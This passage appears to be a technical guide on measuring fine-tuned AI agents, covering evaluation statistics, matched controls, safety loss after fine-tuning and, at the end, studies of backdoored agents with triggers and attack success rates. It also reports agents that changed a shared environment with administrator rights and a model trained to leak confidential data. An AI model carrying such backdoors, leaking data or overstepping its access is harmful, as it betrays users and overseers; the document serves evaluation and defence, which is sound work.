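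Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found a wider spread with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Across seven customer models and 375 tasks, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. On the 114 shop tasks, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. They ran each task only once per customer model, so a few points of the spread are chance, but chance can't explain the 30-point gap on shop tasks.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated customers followed their instructions. According to a model judge, the customers failed to do so in 24.4% of successful episodes. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when a telecom customer opened with a name and phone number. This hardly changed the success rate, but in successful episodes the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. If fine-tuning made an agent less likely to ask for missing details,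 a customer who volunteers everything would hide the problem.

Real people are harder for an agent to serve than most simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of episodes with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

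Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shop tasks by how often GPT-4o had passed them in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants as customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of the five runs. Part of the increase from zero to 30.8% would probably have appeared with any customer, since GPT-4o had failed some of those tasks five times by chance. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that tests with a single simulated customer would never show.

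When comparing an agent before and after fine-tuning, the tester should use the same model to simulate the customer throughout, and fix its version as carefully as the agent's. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated customers and then checking a smaller set of tasks with people.

### Chance variation between runs

Repeated runs differ even when every setting is fixed. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent's best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. A developer who ran each version of an agent once could therefore see a 3-point drop when the underlying success rate had not changed.

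Some tasks contribute much more to this variation than others. *AgentLens* (2026), which covers coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of office tasks in business software, found that one model's score on a single task could differ greatly over three runs, while another model got the same low score each time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran each of five agents five times on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail across runs.

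Sediqin and colleagues first removed episodes that had failed because of infrastructure, treating the absence of tool calls as one sign of such a failure. For a fine-tuned agent, this rule carries the same risk as leaving out malformed actions.

Conditions can also change during a test. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though it didn't measure this formally. Alternating runs of the two agents spreads such effects over both.

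The table lists what a tester should hold fixed and report, with the size of the effects described above.

| Setting | What to report | Measured effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and grader | Versions, tasks run, tasks left out and why | – |
| Model | Weight file or dated version, precision, provider | – |
| Scaffold and prompt | Code version and full prompt | 28.6 points for Devstral-2 |
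| Sampling | Temperature and reasoning effort | 11.0 points for DeepSWE-preview, none clear for Devstral-2 |
| Limits | Steps, time and output length | – |
| Simulated customer | Model, version, prompt and temperature | 8.9 points for GPT-4o, 15.2 for GPT-5.5 |
| Machine | Guaranteed resources and hard limit | 6 points on Terminal-Bench, 1.54 on SWE-bench |
| Trials | Number per task, dates, treatment of outages | 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs |

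### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts each of $N$ tasks $n$ times and passes task $i$ in $c_i$ of its $n$ trials. Its success rate is the average of $c_i/n$ over the tasks. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at the same task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed.

To estimate these, imagine drawing $k$ of the $n$ recorded trials at random, without replacement. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws. Of these, $\binom{c_i}{k}$ contain only passes and $\binom{n-c_i}{k}$ contain only failures, so

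$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With $k = 1$, both equal the success rate. Neither can be estimated this way for $k$ larger than $n$.

Suppose two agents each attempt four tasks four times. Agent A always passes two tasks and never passes the other two. Agent B passes each task in two of four trials.

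| | Passes on the four tasks | Success rate | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 50% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 0% |

For agent B, only one of the six ways to draw two trials gives two passes, hence the 16.7%. If A were an agent before fine-tuning and B the same agent afterwards, the success rate would not change, but a customer who needed the job done right every time could no longer rely on the agent for any task. pass@k is the better measure when someone can check the result and try again, as with a program that has good tests, while pass^k is better when each failure does harm.

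Sediqin and colleagues estimate pass^k by raising each task's observed pass rate to the power $k$. This shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. For example, if an agent's true pass rate on a task is 50%, its chance of passing twice in a row is 25%. With five trials, the shortcut gives an average estimate of 30%, while the formula above gives 25%.

The two measures can differ widely. DeepSWE-preview's success rate in R2E-Gym was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9%, and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. So the agent could do some of the tasks fairly dependably and had almost no chance on others. This variation between tasks also affects how precise a success rate is.

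### The standard error, first for independent episodes

Suppose an agent attempts each of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks three times and passes 144 of the 345 episodes, or 41.74%. (These figures come from a study of backdoored agents, discussed later.) The *standard error* describes how far such a rate typically falls from the true value by chance.

Let $p$ be the true success rate. An episode scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$. The average of $M$ independent episodes has $1/M$ of that variance, and the standard error is the square root:

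$$\text{SE}_{\text{ind}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4174 \times 0.5826}{345}} \approx 0.0265.$$

That is 2.65 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 36.5% to 46.9%.

### Repeated trials on the same tasks

The calculation is wrong here because the 345 trials cover only 115 tasks, each tried three times, and three trials of a hard task will tend to fail together. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent.

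Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of passing task $i$. The variance of an episode splits into a part from differences between tasks and a part from chance within a task:

$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right].$$

The *within-task correlation* $\rho$ is the first part's share of the total, $\text{Var}(p_i)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. It is 0 if the agent has the same chance on every task, and 1 if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. Averaging $n$ trials of each task divides only the second part by $n$. Over $N$ tasks, the standard error is therefore

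$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]} = \text{SE}_{\text{ind}}\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and three trials, the factor is $\sqrt{2}$, so the standard error rises from 2.65 to about 3.75 points and the 95% interval widens to 34.4% to 49.1%. The 345 episodes give about the same precision as 172 episodes on separate tasks would.

Each additional trial per task reduces the error by less than the one before. With the same success rate and correlation, the error is 4.60 points with one trial per task, 3.75 with three and 3.41 with ten. Even unlimited trials would leave an error of 3.25 points, because the benchmark would still have only 115 tasks.

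A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores in R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which on 500 tasks implies a $\rho$ of about 0.5. The same calculation for Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, gives about 0.74. Both values are rough, since ten runs give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation.

A tester can find the standard error without estimating $\rho$ by calculating the share of trials passed on each task, taking the standard deviation of these 115 shares, and dividing by $\sqrt{115}$. Miller calls the more general method, which also handles groups of related tasks, the *clustered standard error*. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, it was three times as large as the simple version.

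WebArena's templates create groups of this kind, with about three tasks in each. If tasks from the same template had a correlation of 0.5 and the templates were all the same size, the standard error would be about 1.5 times the simple one. Each template, with all its tasks and trials, should then be treated as one group.

### When the clustering matters

The right standard error depends on what the tester wants to claim. If the claim is about how the agent would do on other shop tasks of the same kind, the standard error should include the variation between tasks, and in the worked case it is 3.75 points. This assumes that the 115 tasks are roughly a random sample of such tasks, which no benchmark's designers can guarantee.

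If the claim is only about these 115 tasks, then their difficulty is fixed and the only error comes from chance within each task. The $\rho$ term drops out of the formula, and the error is $\sqrt{0.5} \times 2.65$, or 1.88 points.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks is closer to this second case. A hard task is usually hard for both, so its difficulty mostly cancels when the tester subtracts one agent's pass share from the other's, task by task. For two agents with $n$ trials each, Miller's formula for the error of the difference amounts to

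$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{n}\right]},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the agents, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their average within-task variances. If fine-tuning changed the agent's chances by the same amount on every task, $\omega^2$ would be zero.

If both agents resemble the one in the worked case, treating their scores as unrelated gives a difference with an error of 5.31 points. Matching them task by task reduces the error to 2.65 points if $\omega^2$ is zero, or 3.03 if the two agents' chances of success on the tasks have a correlation of 0.9. (The match with the earlier 2.65 is a coincidence that occurs only when $\rho$ is 0.5.) Matching requires the results for each task, so readers of a study that publishes only the two averages have to use the larger error.

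Even so, small losses take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent on their 500 tasks, and a 1-point difference about 36. A single run on 115 tasks is noisier, so by the same method an agent like the one in the worked case would need about 42 runs to detect a 2-point difference and seven to detect a 5-point difference. A claim about other tasks would take more runs, because the calculations assume fixed tasks. Showing that two agents are close enough to count as equal requires a different test, which a later section covers.

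### Intervals for small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on a normal approximation, justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), that is poor when there are few tasks or nearly all of them pass. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 tasks, the intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often.

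The *Wilson interval* is an easy replacement. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $N$ independent tasks, with $z = 1.96$, it runs between

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/N}\left[\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}\right].$$

If an agent passes 48 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the normal interval runs from 90.6% to an impossible 101.4%, and the Wilson interval from 86.5% to 98.9%. If the agent passes all 50, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. When the pass rate is closer to 50%, the two intervals are nearly the same. For 48 passes out of 115, both run from about 33% to 51%.

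The Wilson formula assumes independent episodes, so using a sample size of 345 for three runs of 115 tasks would repeat the earlier mistake. For related tasks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each group of tasks has its own pass rate. It was the only method they tried that gave accurate intervals for grouped tasks at every sample size. The test favoured this model because it also generated the simulated data. But in further simulations where its assumptions about likely success rates were wrong, it generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

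## Comparing a fine-tuned agent with the right control

The developer of a fine-tuned agent can compare it with three other models. The untuned base model shows whether the training helped. A *matched control*, fine-tuned in the same way but without the part of the training suspected of doing damage, shows whether that part did any. The version now in production shows whether the new agent can safely replace it.

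Using the base model as the control takes the least compute of the three options, because it needs no extra training. It is also the most likely to leave a loss undetected.

### Learning the action format

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the AgentInstruct trajectory collection in *AgentTuning*. They had GPT-4 attempt six kinds of task, including online shopping, Linux commands, database queries and chores in a simulated household, and kept the 1,866 trajectories that scored well enough. They then fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2 on a mix of these trajectories and ordinary chat conversations.

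After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 84% of the household tasks, up from 2%, and 30.6% of the database tasks, up from 0.3%. Zeng and colleagues sorted the failures on three of the tasks and found that the untuned models mostly made elementary mistakes, such as choosing invalid actions or repeating themselves. In one episode, the 70-billion-parameter model got an error from a function call and told the user to implement the function. The researchers suspect that the models already had much of the ability and that training let them use it.

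Scores on MiniWoB++, a set of small web-page tasks, support this. Before tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model passed 19.6% of the tasks and the 70-billion-parameter model only 0.7%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at filling in forms. After tuning, the smaller model passed 31.1% and the larger 60.7%.

A model can learn the format very quickly. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that Llama 3.1 8B at first passed almost none of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but passed 34.4% after 20 steps of reinforcement learning. In so few steps, the model probably learned more about the interface than about shopping, though the study doesn't separate the two.

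A small calculation shows how this can hide damage. Let $v$ be the share of episodes in which the agent writes usable actions throughout, and $q$ the share of those episodes in which it completes the task. The success rate is $s = vq$. Suppose that tainted training data teaches the format but makes the agent worse at the work itself:

| Model | $v$ | $q$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base | 0.20 | 0.50 | 10% |
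| Tuned on clean data | 0.95 | 0.50 | 47.5% |
| Tuned on tainted data | 0.95 | 0.40 | 38% |

Compared with the base, the tainted agent has gained 28 points. Compared with the control, it has lost 9.5.

Testers can record $v$ for each model, but comparing $q$ between the base model and a tuned model doesn't solve the problem. The few episodes that a weak model finishes without a format error are likely to be short and easy, which inflates its $q$. A matched control avoids this because it has also learned the format.

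### What a matched control has to match

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 artificial trajectories, some of which contained harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then ran the tuned model 1,000 times through a scenario in which it could leak confidential information, and it did so in 24.9% of runs. The table compares this rate with the rates for the untuned model and four others, each tuned on a different dataset.

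| Comparison model | Its leaking rate | Apparent effect of the harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned base | 4.6% | 20.3 points |
| Tuned on ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% | 17.6 points |
| Tuned on harmless trajectories written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 13.9 points |
| Tuned on harmless trajectories written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 9.4 points |
| Tuned on the harmful trajectories with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% | 0.3 points |

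Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the trajectories for the fourth row as well as the harmful ones, so that row is the closest match for isolating how the request for harmful behaviour affected the data. More than half of the 20.3-point rise over the base also appears in that row, where there was no harmful request.

Both models in the last row leaked about five times as often as the base, so their similar rates don't mean that the harmful dataset did no damage. Removing the harmful steps left the cause of the leaking in place. A developer who doubts a data supplier and builds the control by deleting the supplier's suspicious steps could therefore find no difference and wrongly clear the supplier. The control should replace all of the supplier's trajectories with others on the same tasks, preferably from the same teacher model.

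These rates come from a single prompt, so the 1,000 attempts give a precise estimate of behaviour in that situation but little evidence about others. Dixit also found no scheming by either the base or the tuned models in a second set of scenarios.

To study backdoors, Boisvert and colleagues keep the clean trajectories fixed and vary the number of tampered ones they add. Ready-made controls are less reliable. For example, developers sometimes publish versions of open models with the refusals removed, which can be compared with the originals to estimate how much safety training reduces performance. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) warns that such versions may also differ in numerical precision or prompt template.

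### Replacing the version in production

Comparing an agent with a matched control isn't enough to decide whether to release it. Suppose the production agent passes 60% of shop tasks, while the new agent and its control both pass 52%. The equal scores show no harm from the suspect data, but customers would still get a worse agent than the one in production.

For this decision, the tester should run each version exactly as customers would use it, with its own scaffold, prompts and settings. This comparison can't show which change caused a difference. To find the cause, the tester can run the new weights in the old scaffold and the old weights in the new one.

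New written guidance is also worth testing, even if it looks harmless. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave five models "skills", which are instructions for doing ordinary tasks well. The skills improved ordinary work, but on all three benchmarks they also made all five models take more unsafe actions when the request was harmful. Skills written by experts had this effect too.

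### Held-in and held-out tasks

*Held-in* tasks are of the same kind as the training data, and *held-out* tasks are of a different kind. Zeng and colleagues made this split a central part of their test in 2023. They used six held-in task sets and six held-out ones, including WebArena, plus four tests of general ability such as school mathematics. They rescaled each score so that the average model they tested would get 1. They also trained some models on only the trajectories or only the chat conversations:

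| Llama 2 model | Training data | Held-in | Held-out | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 7B | Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 7B | Trajectories only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 7B | Both | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 70B | None | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 70B | Conversations only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 70B | Trajectories only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 70B | Both | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

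Training the 7B model on trajectories alone multiplied its held-in score by seven but cut its held-out score to less than a quarter of the untuned model's. A developer who tested only the held-in tasks would have called this a success. The 13B model behaved similarly, while the 70B model improved on both kinds of task.

The main result for the 7B model is a 76% rise on held-out tasks, from 0.38 to 0.67. But the same model reached 0.64 when tuned on conversations alone, so the trajectories added only about 5%. They added nothing at 13B and clearly helped only at 70B, where they raised the score from 0.98 to 1.40. Conversations alone nearly quadrupled the 70B model's held-in score, which is good evidence that almost any tuning can improve a weak agent.

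Later studies mostly report gains on both held-in and held-out tasks, but their held-out tasks tend to be closer to the training data. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a 70-billion-parameter teacher, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They tested it on MiniWoB++ and on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software. The held-in tests use tasks from training with new details, and the held-out tests use tasks absent from training. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents that answer questions with a search tool. They trained on two question sets and kept a third, Bamboogle, for testing.

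| Model and test | Training | Held-in, before and after | Held-out, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MiniWoB++ | Imitation | 29.5% → 55.2% | 36.4% → 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MiniWoB++ | Imitation, then reinforcement | 29.5% → 67.2% | 36.4% → 63.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WorkArena | Imitation | 8.3% → 28.4% | 4.2% → 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WorkArena | Imitation, then reinforcement | 8.3% → 35.4% | 4.2% → 28.8% |
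| Qwen2.5 7B, search | Reinforcement | 45.5% → 54.9% (TriviaQA) | 30.7% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, search | Reinforcement | 35.7% → 49.5% (TriviaQA) | 19.5% → 28.5% |

On WorkArena, reinforcement learning added 7 points on held-in tasks and 2.4 on held-out ones. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the held-out gain could easily be due to chance.

WorkArena's held-out part has only seven tasks, and several closely resemble the training tasks. For example, the agent trains on sorting a list of hardware and is tested on sorting a list of assets. Success on such tasks is a poor guide to work in unfamiliar software. The two parts can also differ in difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no training on either, scored 52.5% on the held-in part and 70.0% on the held-out part. Comparing the change in score on each part after training therefore shows transfer better than comparing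 raw scores, which partly reflect task difficulty.

Comparing a fine-tuned agent with its untuned version can also make training look more useful than it was. In the search experiment, the trained 3B agent scored 28.5% on Bamboogle, 9 points more than the untuned agent. But the untuned model scored 26.1% when it answered from memory, without the search tool, and the difference between those two scores is within the noise. Training mostly recovered the accuracy that the model had lost by using the tool.

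Liu and colleagues used a harder test, training on one of four environments and testing on the other three. In early experiments, success in the unseen environments fell as success in the trained one rose. A first round of imitation training protected performance in the environments it covered, but performance dropped significantly in the others. Having the model reason step by step helped a lot in the unseen environments but little in the trained one. Superficial similarity between environments did not reliably predict transfer. For example, training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, helped more with simulated science experiments than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look much more similar to the experiments.

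There is less evidence on shell agents. In a 2023 held-in evaluation on AgentBench's Linux tasks, the 70B model of Zeng and colleagues scored 9.0% before fine-tuning and 21.5% after.

### How training can bias the comparison

Developers often train a student on a teacher's successful attempts at a benchmark's own training tasks, so the student learns mainly what the teacher could already do. Vattikonda and colleagues found that 14 of WorkArena's 33 tasks stayed completely unsolved after training, partly because of the teacher's limits. Keeping only successful attempts can also make the comparison with a control uneven. If the grader accepts 90% of one source's trajectories and 60% of another's, the two training sets will differ in size and probably in difficulty.

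When a benchmark has no training tasks, researchers have to make some. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write new Linux tasks. These could have reproduced test tasks, so they checked for overlap and found no evidence of it. Boisvert and colleagues split τ-bench's 50 airline tasks into 25 for training and 25 for testing. With only 25 test tasks, a single changed result moves the success rate by four percentage points.

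Choosing the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) on the test tasks inflates its score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the tester runs each once on the 115 shop tasks. For the agent in the earlier worked case, a single run has a standard error of about 3.25 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint will look about 5 points better than it is. The base model's score isn't inflated in this way, so the comparison could hide a real loss of 5 points.

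Zeng and colleagues chose their mix of trajectories and conversations by the 7B model's scores on the held-out tasks, so that model's held-out result is probably slightly too high. Vattikonda and colleagues picked checkpoints by held-in scores, which biases the held-out scores less. However, they also averaged the best two of ten reinforcement-learning runs, to match an imitation run from the top tenth of its group. This makes the two training methods comparable, but the gain over the base model is what a developer might get after many tries. Zhan and colleagues chose checkpoints using 3,610 separate questions. Liu and colleagues averaged the last four checkpoints instead of choosing one.

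The scaffold can favour either the fine-tuned agent or the control. DeepSWE-preview did relatively well in the scaffold it had trained on, as described earlier. By contrast, Vattikonda and colleagues found that showing the agent an error message after each invalid action helped when reinforcement learning started from the untuned model, but not after imitation, probably because imitation had already removed most of those errors. The measured benefit of training may therefore depend on how much the scaffold helps agents recover from errors.

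Agents can also affect each other's results by changing a shared environment. Some of the agents that Vattikonda and colleagues trained had administrator rights in WorkArena and changed its pages to save clicks. The changes persisted and later made other agents fail. If the control runs after the fine-tuned agent in such an environment, it will look worse than it is.

Finally, two training runs on the same data can produce agents of different quality, because the random seed changes details such as the order of the examples. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true success rate between such runs, and suppose the developer trains $m$ agents with the suspect ingredient and $m$ without it. The error of the difference between the two averages is then

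$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{2\tau^2}{m}},$$

where $\text{SE}_{\text{test}}$ is the error from testing alone. If $\tau$ is 3 points and $m = 1$, the error is at least 4.2 points however many episodes the tester runs. Three seeds per condition bring that minimum down to 2.4.

### General ability and harmful requests

An agent's other abilities can fall while its task success rate rises. In Zeng and colleagues' table, training on trajectories alone cut the 7B model's general score by about two thirds, and adding conversations prevented this. None of Dixit's models lost points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. However, one of them leaked in a quarter of its attempts, and a developer who checked only general ability would have missed that change.

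Training on harmless tasks can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful ones. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on ordinary web tasks. They measured success on WebArena-Lite, then gave each agent 63 harmful web tasks.

| Model | WebArena-Lite success | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Neither |
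|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 44.4% → 30.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 69.8% → 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 82.5% → 30.2% |

Hahm and colleagues describe a consistent loss of safety, but only Llama refused less often after training. GLM and Qwen hardly refused anything before training, and mostly failed at the harmful tasks. Training seems to have made them better at all web tasks, including harmful ones. The result is still more harm, but the remedy may differ. The numbers are also rough, since another table in the paper gives 76.2% for what appears to be the same tuned Llama agent.

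Agents that write code showed a clearer loss of caution. The refusal rate fell in all five models that Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned to write code. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, and the share of harmful tasks completed rose from 50.2% to 77.8%.

The untuned base is the only control here, so these results can't show whether agent trajectories are worse than other training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even entirely harmless examples can weaken safety training. Dixit found that scores on four standard safety tests got worse by similar amounts in nearly all of the tuned models, whatever their training data, while the leaking rate depended strongly on the data.

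Zhan and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of turning a model into an agent. They tested Qwen2.5 7B on 313 harmful requests. It answered 14.3% of them harmfully on its own, 27.3% with a search tool, and 36.3% after training to answer ordinary questions with that tool. Of the 22-point rise, 13 points came from the tool and 9 from the training.

The rate of harmful answers also depended on the training algorithm. The 36.3% comes from a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO. With another, GRPO, the trained agent gave harmful answers to only 20.0% of the requests, fewer than the untuned agent. Both trained agents answered about 55% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so the difference in harmful answers did not show up in their success rates. When Zhan and colleagues added harmful requests to the PPO training and rewarded safe, helpful replies, the harmful rate dropped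 to 0.2% and the TriviaQA score stayed the same.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, offers a more hopeful result. Plaut used ToolEmu, whose 144 tasks are mostly legitimate requests that a careless agent could carry out dangerously, such as freeing disk space by deleting important files. Four open models scored so badly on safety at the start that further training could hardly show a loss. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and for helpfulness afterwards. Let $S_{\text{both}}$ be the safety score after the two stages, $S_{\text{safe}}$ the score after safety training alone, and $S_{\text{help}}$ the score after helpfulness training alone. The share of the safety gain that survived was

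$$\frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}} = 84\%.$$

The model trained only for helpfulness is the matched control. The rest of the design is also worth copying. Plaut repeated the experiment with three seeds, drew a new split of 72 training and 72 test tasks for each seed, and scored every model with a judge not used in its training. The finding doesn't contradict Hahm and colleagues, because handling a legitimate request carelessly is a different fault from obeying a harmful one.

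### A plan for one agent

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune an open 8-billion-parameter model as a retail agent. It has 4,000 trajectories from τ-bench's retail training tasks, 400 of which it bought from a supplier it doesn't know well.

For the control, the company replaces those 400 with its own trajectories on the same tasks, using the supplier's teacher model if it can identify that model. It then trains three agents on each dataset with identical settings and matching seeds. It keeps 50 of the 500 training tasks out of both datasets and uses them to choose checkpoints.

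The company tests these six agents, along with the base model and its production agent, on the 115 shop tasks, the 50 airline tasks and AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Three trials per task make 6,288 episodes in total. The company resets the environment before each episode, alternates between the agents and records how many episodes end in malformed actions. It also gives every agent the same general-ability test and the same harmful requests, and counts completions, refusals and failures separately.

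The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Agent | Shop | Airline | AgentDojo | Malformed endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base | 12% | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Control, average of three | 46% | 30% | 41% | 4% |
| With supplier's data, average of three | 45% | 22% | 33% | 4% |
| In production | 43% | 31% | 40% | 5% |

The new agent beats the base model on all three benchmarks. Compared with the control, it scores nearly the same on the shop benchmark and 8 points lower on each of the other two, which suggests that the supplier's data made it worse at tasks outside the shop. It also scores lower than the production agent on those two benchmarks, so the company shouldn't release it for general use.

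The eight-point drop on the airline tasks is only four tasks per run, so the company should check that it appears in all three pairs of agents before blaming the supplier, and run more trials if it doesn't. To judge the one-point difference on the shop tasks, the company needs to have decided before the test how large a loss it would accept.

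## How studies of backdoored agents measured clean performance

Security researchers have built backdoored agents and tested whether they can still do ordinary tasks. Six studies from 2024 to October 2026 tested this with different models, benchmarks and controls. In several of them, the tables show larger drops in clean performance than the papers' summaries suggest.

### Four rates from two kinds of episode

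An episode either contains the trigger or it doesn't. In both cases, a tester can check whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the planted behaviour, which gives four rates:

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes that the grader passes | Clean performance | Success under the trigger |
| Share of episodes with the planted behaviour | False trigger rate (FTR) | Attack success rate (ASR) |

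Most studies report clean performance together with the attack success rate (ASR), because a normal agent with no backdoor also has high clean performance, and a badly damaged agent can have a high ASR. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B and found that several of the resulting models had an ASR of 100% but completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks, so anyone who tried them would see that they were broken.

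An attack success rate (ASR) needs a control too, because an agent without a backdoor may sometimes show the planted behaviour. In 2024, Yang and colleagues published one of the first studies of backdoored agents. In one of their experiments, the planted behaviour was buying a particular brand in a simulated shop. The backdoored agent bought that brand in 78% of episodes with the trigger. Two agents tuned on untampered data bought it in 7% and 9% of episodes, presumably because it was sometimes a sensible choice. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 70 percentage points.

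The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how many attempts the agent gets at each request. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a command-line agent that carried out the planted behaviour in 50.9% of single attempts. With 32 attempts at each request, it did so at least once for 92.7% of requests. The first figure is a single-attempt success rate and the second is a pass@32, so an ASR of one type shouldn't be compared with an ASR of the other.

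Success under the trigger is the rate studies report least often. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in *BackdoorAgent* for agents that answer questions, write code, shop on the web and drive a simulated car. They interfered with the agents' plans, memory or tool results instead of fine-tuning the models, so each agent could serve as its own control. Qwen2.5 72B completed 78.45% of the coding tasks normally and 75.89% under one of the attacks, which had an ASR of 88.34%. In many episodes, the agent must therefore have both completed the task and carried out the planted behaviour.

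Feng and colleagues conclude that attacks with a high attack success rate often reduce accuracy only slightly, and sometimes raise it. One of their two examples is wrong. They write that Kimi K2's accuracy on questions rose from 71.25% to 73.77% under one attack, but their results table gives 56.39% for that attack, a loss of about 15 points. The 73.77% figure belongs to the attack in the next column.

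### Correct steps and correct commands

Two of the studies measured ordinary ability without checking whether the agent finished a task. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used the *follow step ratio*, the share of steps where the agent does the right thing. Its models, now only of historical interest, were ChatGLM3 6B and AgentLM 7B and 13B, which Zeng and colleagues had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on AgentInstruct. The tests used a tenth of AgentInstruct's trajectories for Linux commands, online shopping and Mind2Web, a set of web-navigation tasks. The controls were the same models without further tuning.

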